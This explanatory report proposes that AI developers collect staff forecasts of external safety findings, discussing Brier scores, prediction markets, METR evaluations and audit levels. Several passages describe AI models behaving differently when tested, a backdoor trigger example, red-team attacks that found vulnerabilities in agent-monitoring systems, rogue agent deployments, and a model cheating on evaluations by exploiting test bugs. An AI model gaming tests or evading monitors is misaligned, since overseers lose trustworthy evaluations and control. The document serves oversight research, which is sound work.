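# Staff forecasts of external safety findings as an early warning at AI developers

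## What is the proposal, and what could the forecasts reveal?

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, increasingly let outsiders examine their models and safety practices in external evaluations. The evaluator may be a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), an auditor, a government institute or a regulator. Each specific result is called a finding, for example that testers got a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen.

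The proposal is to ask the company's employees, before the external evaluators report, how likely they think particular findings are. If many employees expect a bad result and their managers do not, the managers have a reason to look for a problem without waiting for the evaluators, who might miss it.

The developer would first write down findings that the evaluators might make, each precise enough for a judge to decide later whether it occurred. The managers responsible for the model would then record a probability for each finding, called the official estimate. Employees would privately give their own probabilities, called the insider forecasts. A comparison group of informed people outside the company could answer the same questions without inside knowledge. After the evaluators reported, the organisers would compare all the forecasts with the actual findings.

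The proposal rests on a guess about how bad news travels in companies. An engineer who built a safeguard may know that it breaks easily but may never have told a senior manager, because nobody asked or because the last person to complain got nowhere. Giving a number for what a red team will find takes less courage than writing a memo, and it doesn't require accusing anyone. The forecasts might therefore reveal a particular safety problem. They might also reveal a weak safety culture, meaning that people have poor shared habits for noticing, reporting and acting on danger.

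### Origins in work on predicting models

The idea of scoring a developer's predictions goes back at least to a blog post, *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023). Hubinger was worried about behavioural tests, in which testers give a model tasks and watch what it does. These tests can measure what a model is able to do, but they work less well for alignment (whether the model has the aims its developers intended), because a capable model could recognise the test and behave well while it lasts. Hubinger wanted evaluators to also check whether the developer understands what sort of model it has produced and why.

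Hubinger considered prediction as one way to measure that understanding and found it insufficient. A developer might predict a model's behaviour well on tasks that testers can run but still be wrong about the cases that matter, some of which nobody can stage in advance. The usual example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of an enormous number that nobody has managed to factor, so no tester can produce the trigger. A developer could also cheat, in a sense, by training a second, similar model and observing its behaviour, which would give good predictions but no new understanding. The term "prediction-based evaluation" comes from Hubinger's post, but Hubinger was not recommending such evaluations and corrected a reader who summarised the post as a call for them.

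Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, took the idea further and turned it into a procedure. Chan's main example is a regulator that must approve risky models before release:

1. The developer submits a model with its own test results, and the regulator builds a further set of tests with the same category of task and a wider variety of inputs.
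2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored setting where it cannot run the new tests.
3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail.
4. For each test, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer hands in its predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model actually does.

A developer whose predictions are little more accurate than a coin toss probably does not know how its model will behave in new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, demand closer monitoring or block the release until the predictions improve.

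A coin toss is a crude standard for judging forecasts, since some questions are easy and others are nearly impossible. Chan therefore suggests a control group whose members know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that predicts worse than this group likely has a poor grasp of its own model. The comparison group in the staff version serves the same purpose.

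Chan is unsure whether the proposal is worth the effort, for three reasons. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them instead of predicting results. If the regulator punishes developers for underestimating a model's dangerous abilities, they will learn to exaggerate them, so Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction. Finally, nobody may be able to predict test results well, in which case all the scores will be similar and the regulator will learn little from them.

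There is some evidence on that last point. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored forecasts of AI models' performance on two standard tests, one of mathematics problems and one of exam questions. The post's author and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best, and their probabilities matched what happened reasonably well. A group of AI experts had similar central guesses but was probably too confident about the extremes. So prediction was possible, and forecasters differed in skill. Whether a particular red team will break a particular safeguard is likely to be harder to foresee, though, because scores on a standard test follow a trend.

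### From one evaluation team to many employees

Chan had in mind an actor such as the team that runs a company's model tests, and suggested that developers experiment with the method internally. Asking a large part of the staff changes what the exercise measures. In Chan's procedure, the developer gives one answer per test, and a bad score means that it does not understand its model, which is a failure of science. With two hundred separate answers, the organisers may discover that someone in the company understands the model very well but the official estimate ignores what that person knows. That is a failure of communication and needs a different fix.

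Chan also bars the developer from running the tests in advance, because copying out a result shows no insight. An early warning doesn't need this restriction, since its organisers want to hear from an employee who tried a similar attack last month and got through in an afternoon.

The other large difference is timing. Chan's regulator learns something only after scoring the predictions, while an organiser can compare insider forecasts with the official estimate on the day the forecasts come in.

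Hubinger's main objection is weaker here, since nobody would treat a good staff forecast as proof that the company understands its model. But it still applies in part, because low forecasts are not evidence that a model is safe. A danger that no evaluator can trigger will never become a finding, so employees who forecast findings accurately would give it a low probability.

### What developers have tried so far

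No AI developer appears to have published a trial of the full method, with insider forecasts, an official estimate and an outside result. A developer may have run one without publishing it. Google started an internal prediction market called Gleangen in 2020, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, most of it is confidential because employees forecast matters involving company secrets.

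Anthropic has come closest in public. For its Claude Opus 4.6 model it surveyed 16 staff members, and the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The company relied mainly on the answers when it concluded that the model could not automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed this reasoning and thought that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults that anyone designing a staff forecast would want to avoid:

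- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% had to tick the same box.
- The survey's title named the risk level in question, and a heading asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought that both could nudge people towards low answers.
- Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic went back to these five for clarification, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Four of them ended up below 50%, and one never answered the question directly.

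METR saw only summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It also agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. It advised letting people give any percentage, asking more people, and wording the questions neutrally.

Anthropic left the outlying answers to its next survey unchanged. Its April 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall in a clarifying conversation, as they had the previous time, and judged the survey consistent with the model being below the threshold. A minority of staff rated the model well above the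 official assessment, which is the sort of difference the proposal looks for. But Anthropic had asked staff for their own judgement of the model, and no external evaluation was due to settle who was right.

Other parts of the method exist separately. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts by Anthropic staff with those of US adults. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, so a developer can evidently collect forecasts from many of its staff. However, the questions were about AI progress in general, and staff were compared with a cross-section of the public rather than with informed outsiders.

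Evaluators already collect information from staff. METR (2026) used a questionnaire and a researcher interview in its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a longer study of Anthropic, for which METR's team read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. In both cases, employees supplied evidence for the findings rather than forecasting them.

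### Probabilities, Brier scores and prediction markets

Developers usually state their official view of a risk in words. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". The difference between a staff forecast of 45% and a rating of "low" can't be calculated, so the method needs numbers from both the staff and the developer, and a way to judge them afterwards.

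A single probability forecast is hard to call right or wrong. If a manager gives a finding a 10% chance and it then occurs, the manager may have been mistaken or merely unlucky. It is easier to tell which over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

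Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The squaring has a purpose, which is to make honesty the best policy. Suppose an engineer believes that the chance of a finding is p but reports q. The score that the engineer should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

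The engineer's report, q, affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. An engineer who believes 70% and reports it can expect a score of 0.21, while one who believes 70% but reports a reassuring 10% can expect a worse score of 0.57. This argument for honest reporting holds only for people who care only about the score. An employee who cares more about a manager's good opinion may still prefer to report 10%.

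A prediction market instead collects forecasts by having participants trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if the event happens. At a price of 45 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is higher than 45% expects to gain by buying, and the buying pushes the price up, so the price can be read roughly as a probability. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* traces this reasoning to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered local knowledge better than a central planner could. It adds that companies including Google and Microsoft have experimented with small internal markets.

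Prediction markets inside a company have problems that large public ones mostly avoid, including few traders, weak incentives and traders with ulterior motives (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013, *Corporate Prediction Markets*). A market also shows everyone a single price, which hides who believes what, and that matters here. An organiser with access to individual trades can recover this information. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed individual trades at Google and found that people who sat within a few feet of one another traded alike. A private survey is a simpler way to get the same detail.

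### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to hand a new model to an outside red team, and the model has safeguards meant to make it refuse to help with biological weapons. Staff would forecast whether the testers will get past those safeguards within 40 hours of work. A real forecasting question would also have to specify what counts as getting past them and who decides.

The managers' official estimate is 10%, while the median employee says 45%. The typical answer is 70% among safety engineers and 15% among product staff. The forecast gap, the difference between the insider forecast and the official estimate, is 35 percentage points, and the company knows this before the red team starts work.

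| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if the testers get through | Brier score if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official estimate | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Staff median | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Safety engineers | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Product staff | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |

A single evaluation can give one side a bad score without showing that it forecasts badly, and it takes a series of findings to show that. If the testers get through, the staff median scores 0.30, much better than the managers' 0.81. But the staff median put the chance of this at 45% and the managers put it at 10%, so the result favours the staff by a factor of only 4.5. If the testers fail, the result favours the managers by a factor of only about 1.6 (90% against 55%).

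A manager who saw only the median would also mistake a split among staff for general uncertainty. One camp in this company thinks the safeguards will probably fail and the other thinks they will almost certainly hold, so there may be hardly anyone who believes the median figure of 45%.

### Four signals

The forecast gap suggests that people in the company know something that they have not told managers, or that managers have heard and discounted. It may also have an innocent explanation, such as a repair due before the test that managers know about but most staff do not. The comparison group of informed outsiders helps distinguish these cases. If outsiders also forecast 45%, the staff may be relying on common knowledge about how often safeguards fail, and the managers' 10% is the outlier. If outsiders forecast 15%, the staff probably know something specific.

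The official estimate also has to be the number that the responsible people privately believe, and they have to record it before they see the staff's answers. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the same report called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If someone had compared staff opinion with the public sentence alone, part of the gap would have reflected cautious drafting rather than ignorance among managers.

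Staff and official forecasts can also be wrong together. For example, the staff median might be 8% and the official estimate 10%, yet the red team gets through on the first afternoon. In that case the company's own testing missed a weakness that nobody knew about, so better communication would not have helped. This is close to what Chan's procedure would detect. One such surprise may be bad luck, but if a company gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated findings and eight of them occur, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The error becomes visible only when the evaluators report, so it can improve the next round of testing but gives no early warning in the current one.

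When groups disagree, one may know something the other doesn't. In the example, the safety engineers' forecast is 55 percentage points above the product staff's, and the obvious next step is to ask the engineers what they have seen. They may just be more pessimistic because of their profession, and the record of past forecasts can help check this. If findings to which safety engineers gave a 70% chance have occurred only a third of the time, the company should discount their next 70% forecast.

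Finally, people may decline to take part. For example, 80% of the product staff might answer but only 20% of the team that built the safeguards. That team may be afraid to answer, too busy, or convinced that nothing will come of the exercise. A low response rate from one team is weak evidence about any particular finding but better evidence about safety culture. Like the forecast gap and the split between groups, it is available before the evaluation results.

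### What employees know that outsiders do not

The proposal assumes that employees know things outsiders don't. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders tried to estimate how much of an advantage people get from working inside an AI company. They compared it to letting a well-connected outside researcher see now everything he would otherwise learn some months later. They guessed that a job at a leading company gave the same advantage as about two and a half months of such foresight. Company staff they asked gave a similar median answer. They stress that their figure is a guess and would welcome a proper survey.

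The figure is only two and a half months for several reasons. Companies now release models soon after finishing them, so staff no longer have a long head start on what a model can do, whereas OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before the public saw it. Insiders can also be surprised, as OpenAI's own staff were by the reception of ChatGPT. And companies limit which employees know which secrets. Buck and Anders reckon that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive, but there is still a good deal the employee never sees.

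The advantage is larger for safety work, the area that matters for this proposal. The two authors think the most important inside knowledge is about how the company trains a model to behave, which problems keep coming up, how staff deal with them, and how the company prevents misuse. Employees can also see how colleagues react to evidence of trouble and which of them to trust. These things aren't secret, but they are hard to judge from outside. When a red team attacks safeguards, it is testing something employees built and have probably seen fail.

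Even outsiders with unusual access depend on the company for much of what they know and can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors. Betting markets provide a hint that inside knowledge has predictive value. The Information reported that four accounts on the betting site Polymarket together made over $13,000 betting on the release date of an OpenAI model in December 2025, and that such wins had fed suspicions of inside knowledge. Nobody has shown that the account holders worked at OpenAI, and they may just have been lucky.

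None of this evidence compares employees with their own managers, the comparison that a forecast gap depends on. A chief executive has access to more secrets than an engineer, but the engineer has closer contact with one component. Only a record of forecasts and results could show whether that is enough to beat the official estimate.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the company treats a forecast gap of 30 points or more as an alarm. The 35-point gap in the invented example would set it off. How worried managers should then be depends on how common hidden problems are and how often the alarm goes off when there is no hidden problem.

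Take a hidden problem to mean a serious weakness that management has not heard of, and suppose that one exists in 10% of evaluations. Suppose also that the alarm sounds in 60% of the cases with a hidden problem and in 15% of the cases without. These rates are invented too, since nobody has measured them at an AI developer. Out of 1,000 evaluations, 100 have a hidden problem, and 60 of those set off the alarm. The other 900 produce 135 false alarms. That makes 195 alarms, of which 60 are genuine. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses the same sum as

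P(problem | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.195 ≈ 0.31.

An alarm raises the probability of a hidden problem from 10% to about 31%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 5%. Because more than two in three alarms are false, an alarm is a poor reason to cancel a release, but it justifies spending a few days talking to the safety engineers and attacking the safeguards again.

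False alarms are the main reason these figures are low. If better questions cut them from 15% to 5% of the cases without a problem, an alarm would mean a 57% chance that something was wrong. A second signal, such as a split between groups, would also help. If the split were as informative as the forecast gap and independent of it, the two together would raise the probability to 64%. The actual gain would be smaller because the signals are not independent, since the same safety engineers who push up the median also create the split.

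Fear would make the alarm less informative. Suppose employees are afraid to answer honestly and understate the risk, so that the alarm sounds in only 20% of the cases with a hidden problem and in 15% of the others. An alarm then raises the probability of a hidden problem from 10% to just 13%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 9.5%. Managers at such a company would learn almost nothing from a survey that raised no alarm.

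## What do outside evaluators do at AI developers, and which findings can be forecast?

Managers can't tell whether a forecast gap was a true or false alarm until the evaluators report. Evaluators' results range from test scores to opinions on how a company makes decisions, and the company often has some say over what becomes public. Anyone who wants to score staff forecasts therefore needs to know how these evaluations work before writing the questions.

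### Who examines the models

Much outside testing happens shortly before a company releases a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers use outside assessors to confirm their own results, add an independent method, and supplement their expertise. The assessors may examine what the model can do or how well its safeguards work.

METR is one of the best documented of these evaluators. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers cooperated on 12, and the other three covered Chinese models that METR tested without the developers' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it usage credits and access to models.

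Governments test models too, through the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked developers who tests their models before release. One developer had worked with both government bodies, METR and two other independent testers. Another planned to share its model with outside organisations but preferred not to name them. METR also works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

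Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed outside evaluation as of December 2025 and found it limited. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. A few collaborations with government institutes gave more access, for example to internal documents and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Evaluators mostly tested what models can do and how they tend to behave, and few looked at safety culture. Taking part was voluntary, contracts were confidential, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing but also know the practice they criticise.

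During 2026, some outside evaluation shifted from single models to whole companies. Tests at release miss models that a company uses only internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a company are a much more promising way to judge misalignment risk than tests at release.

### One engagement from start to finish

METR announced in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it would assess each developer as a whole and combine the results into a public report on the industry. The first attempt began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

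The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on the agreements. Under them, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. It also shared confidential information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR used a questionnaire in this process. It had tried something similar in 2025, when OpenAI answered what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5.

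Few people know about an outside evaluation in progress. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know an unreleased model's abilities, when it is being evaluated or which developer made it. If a company wants forecasts from two hundred employees, the evaluator has to let many more people know about the test.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR then wrote a private report for each company, got the companies' approval for the confidential information it would disclose, and wrote a public report of over 300 pages. The public report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

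METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about what the companies could do to the result:

- Until it had approved the release of its confidential information, any company could leave without the public being told.
- Companies could redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
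- Companies received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date. They had no right to approve the report, but METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

To keep good relations with the companies, METR also chose to challenge relatively few redactions and to leave out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

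Silent exits can make accurate forecasts score worse than overly optimistic ones. Suppose staff correctly give a severe finding a 40% chance in each of ten engagements, and four of the ten produce one. If the company leaves two of those four, the public sees eight reports, two of which contain a severe finding. On those eight, the staff's average Brier score is 0.21, which is worse than the 0.19 of a forecaster who always said 25%. On all ten, the staff would have scored better, with 0.24 against 0.26. The organiser should therefore score forecasts against the private reports and record every engagement that ended early.

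Terms also differ between contracts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and it didn't change any conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It could also publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, despite the heavy redactions described earlier. The public report would therefore have been enough to answer a forecasting question about the main conclusion, but perhaps not one about the underlying evidence.

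### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator who spends three weeks with a model knows much less than one who spends a year inside the company, but both may report that they found no serious problem. To show this difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditors can be in their conclusion, so an audit at a high level may still conclude that a company is unsafe.

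| Level | Length | Whom the auditors interview | Estimated cost | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | $300,000–600,000 | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Staff in safety, security, policy and product | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
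| AAL-3, high | Several years | All relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Highly sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Staff, at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The authors stress that the costs are very uncertain. Stating what an audit may miss could narrow the audit expectation gap, the difference between what people expect of auditors and what they believe auditors deliver.

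At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. The paper lists METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, among the first audits at this level. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's tests and check whether staff follow the written procedures. According to the paper, AAL-2 could be ready by early to mid-2026, while AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if major investment began soon. METR's spring exercise covered more than individual models, as AAL-2 requires, but it covered only a month and relied partly on information from the companies.

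Staff interviews get broader as the levels rise. At AAL-2, auditors talk to people in several departments and compare what they hear with official policy. They assess safety culture across the whole company only at AAL-3, where they have continuous access to internal messages about safety. A developer can't yet buy a high-assurance audit to get an early indication of its safety culture, but it could collect staff forecasts in an afternoon. But interviews, unlike a survey, let an auditor ask why someone is worried.

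### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors under an agreement with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the agreement as a four-point plan that continues the American policy of self-regulation. The administration met the companies in early December 2026 to set deadlines. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

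The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, because otherwise those who don't do the work properly can undercut those who do. The auditor has a commercial interest in such rules, but forecasters would need them too. Staff could easily forecast whether their company will hire an auditor by the deadline, but managers would learn nothing about hidden dangers from the answer. Staff can't usefully forecast whether the auditor will find the company's models safe until someone defines "safe" and sets a date for the auditor's conclusion.

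Laws can influence which dangers an auditor looks for. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with those covered by two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three fully cover information security. The EU code also fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, while the state laws cover both only in part. The EU code partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the state laws don't cover at all. If employees forecast such harms, an auditor working only from state law might never look for them, and the forecasts would go untested.

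### Weaknesses that the developers had missed

Two exercises in 2026 showed that outsiders can find problems a developer hasn't found. Both tested the monitoring systems that companies use to catch misbehaviour by their own AI agents. In March, METR's *Updates* reported that a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had discovered several novel vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research also spent three weeks and found novel vulnerabilities.

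The monitoring may still have been useful despite both results. METR wrote in its progress report that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, and that current models would find it very hard to do what a METR researcher did at Anthropic.

An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise there, separately from METR's risk assessment. That person may have suspected a weakness or may only have thought a test was due. Neither company has published forecasts by the engineers who built the monitoring, so outsiders can't tell whether those engineers expected the result. Either exercise would have been a good trial of insider forecasts, because each had a fixed length and tested monitoring that employees knew well.

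Outside evaluators can also catch mistakes in a developer's reports. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on the staff survey described earlier, and METR (2026) noticed that the report had counted one missing answer as negative. This small error made the official summary slightly more reassuring than the survey results.

Evaluators also report problems that the developer found first. During the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI told METR about incidents of misbehavior by the model, and METR took this as a good sign about OpenAI's ability to notice them. A forecasting question should exclude problems that the company has already disclosed to the evaluator. Otherwise some employees could score well by repeating what their managers already know.

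### Which findings make good questions

A forecasting question is useful if people will agree on its answer and employees are likely to know something about it that their managers don't. Questions about some kinds of findings meet one criterion well and the other poorly.

| Finding | Who decides the outcome | Time to an answer | Effect of negotiation or redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | A scoring program, under rules set by the evaluator | Days or weeks | Small if the scoring rules are fixed beforehand |
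| Bypass within fixed hours | The testers, using a written definition of success | The fixed hours plus time to confirm | The method may stay secret, but the testers can still give a yes or no |
| Count of severe findings | The evaluator, perhaps after discussion with the company | Weeks or months | Large, since findings can be merged, downgraded or left out |
| Judgement on governance | Reviewers, using their own opinion | Usually months | The main verdict may survive while the reasons disappear |

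**Test scores** can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating, so they are a less safe choice for forecasts than they look. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by exploiting bugs in the test. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

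Suppose an employee had given a 70% chance that the estimate would exceed 24 hours. The employee's Brier score would be 0.49 under the standard rule and 0.09 under either of the other two. The standard estimate also had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, so the data did not show whether the true figure was above 24. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Anyone writing a forecasting question about an evaluation result therefore has to specify in advance how cheating will be treated and whether the central estimate alone determines the answer.

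Such trouble may become more common. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, explains that another language model often does the scoring, so the scoring may be unreliable too.

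Even a clean score may reveal little about hidden problems. Outsiders can often forecast the score from the trend, and a developer can often run the same test or a similar one itself. Employees may forecast it accurately without revealing anything managers needed to hear.

Whether testers will bypass a safeguard within a fixed number of hours is probably the best type of question for an early warning. The engineers who built the safeguard may know where it is weak, and the outcome is a clear yes or no. Brundage and colleagues note that red-teaming depends on skill, so forecasters should know roughly how experienced the team is and how much access it will have. Managers can't infer much about what an amateur could do in a weekend from a forecast about a specialist team with 40 hours.

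Redaction causes fewer problems here than elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute describes a proposal by its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, including insights into jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). An evaluator who does this can still tell the organiser whether a jailbreak worked.

**A count of severe findings** is a broader forecasting target, but someone has to decide what is severe and whether two related weaknesses count as one. METR's published summaries mention "several" vulnerabilities at Anthropic and "a number of" them at OpenAI, which would not settle a forecast of more than five. The organiser would need the evaluator's full list, with severity ratings from before the company commented on the draft. Asking for the chance of at least one severe finding and the chance of at least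 four is also better than asking for an expected number, because the Brier score applies to probabilities.

**A judgement on governance** comes closest to safety culture and is the hardest to score. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's February report accepted the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. If staff had forecast whether METR would "disagree with the report", both sides could have claimed to be right. METR also published two versions of the review, one of the original report and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. A clearer question would have been whether METR's review of the original report would say in its executive summary that the evidence was inadequate to support the main conclusion, which it did.

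These forecasts also take a long time to resolve. In the August report, Anthropic assessed models as of 15 July, and METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months later. By then the company may have newer models and different procedures. Employees also have to predict the reviewers' temperament as well as their own company's conduct, and they may know little about the reviewers.

### Turning a vague question into one that a judge can settle

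A manager's first draft might be: "Will the red team find serious problems with our monitoring of AI agents?" Two reasonable judges could read the same report and disagree about the answer. A version that a judge could settle might read:

> A red team will begin testing our monitoring of AI agents on 1 March 2027. By the end of its fifteenth working day, will it have completed any of the ten prohibited actions on the attached list without the monitoring system raising an alert? The version and settings in use on 1 March count, and later repairs do not change the answer. The leader of the red team will decide the answer from the complete, unredacted log by 15 April, without seeing the forecasts. If the company stops the test early, the answer is yes if the red team has already succeeded; otherwise the question is void.

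The list of ten actions replaces the word "serious", whose meaning the company and the evaluator could otherwise dispute after seeing the results. Specifying the version guards against what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift, in which small changes to filters or settings make a system behave differently from the one the evaluators examined. Without the clause on repairs, the company could fix a weakness before publication and then say that the monitoring had worked. Such repairs are desirable, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to allow them, but a repaired weakness should still count toward the outcome that employees were forecasting.

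The judge uses the unredacted log because the public report may leave out the relevant detail. They decide without seeing the forecasts, which might influence a borderline call. Because the judge works for the evaluator, the evaluation contract has to allow them to give the organiser a yes or no privately.

The last two sentences deal with the silent exit by stopping a company from cancelling the test to get rid of a result it doesn't like. They also introduce a slight bias, because stopping a test early can remove only "no" answers. When publishing the scores inside the company, the organiser should therefore include the number of void questions.

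A question this precise can miss other serious weaknesses. An engineer who knows of a weakness unrelated to the ten actions should honestly give a low probability, which would reassure the managers for the wrong reason. Adding questions about other parts of the system reduces this risk, but the organisers can only write questions about dangers that somebody has already thought of.

A record of forecasts also builds up slowly. METR's list of updates shows six pieces of work on Anthropic in 2026 and two on OpenAI, counting reviews of company reports as well as tests. At five questions per piece, Anthropic's staff could have made about thirty forecasts in a year and OpenAI's about ten. Answers to questions about the same evaluation also tend to be correlated, because one skilled tester or one careless repair can decide several of them, so thirty answers provide less evidence than thirty unrelated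 ones would.

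## What happened when companies asked staff to bet on their own projects?

AI developers have published no record of this kind, but companies in other industries have collected forecasts from employees since the 1990s. They mostly used prediction markets, in which staff bet on sales, deadlines and product quality. Economists later compared the market prices with the actual outcomes.

The fullest study, by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, examined markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials. They circulated a draft in 2013 and published the final version in 2015, with Koch disguised as "Firm X". Cowgill had helped set up Google's market as an employee and later received research funding from the company, so he had a stake in its reputation.

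### Who traded, on what and for how much

Google let every employee trade. Most of the serious questions concerned the company's quarterly goals, such as whether a product would launch on time or how many users Gmail would have. Traders started each quarter with equal amounts of play money, which they could exchange for raffle tickets at its end. The prizes were worth $10,000 a quarter, or $25 to $100 per active trader. About a third of the questions were just for fun, including one on the quality of a new Star Wars film. Cowgill and colleagues found that trading on fun and serious questions rose and fell together, so the fun ones may have drawn people in.

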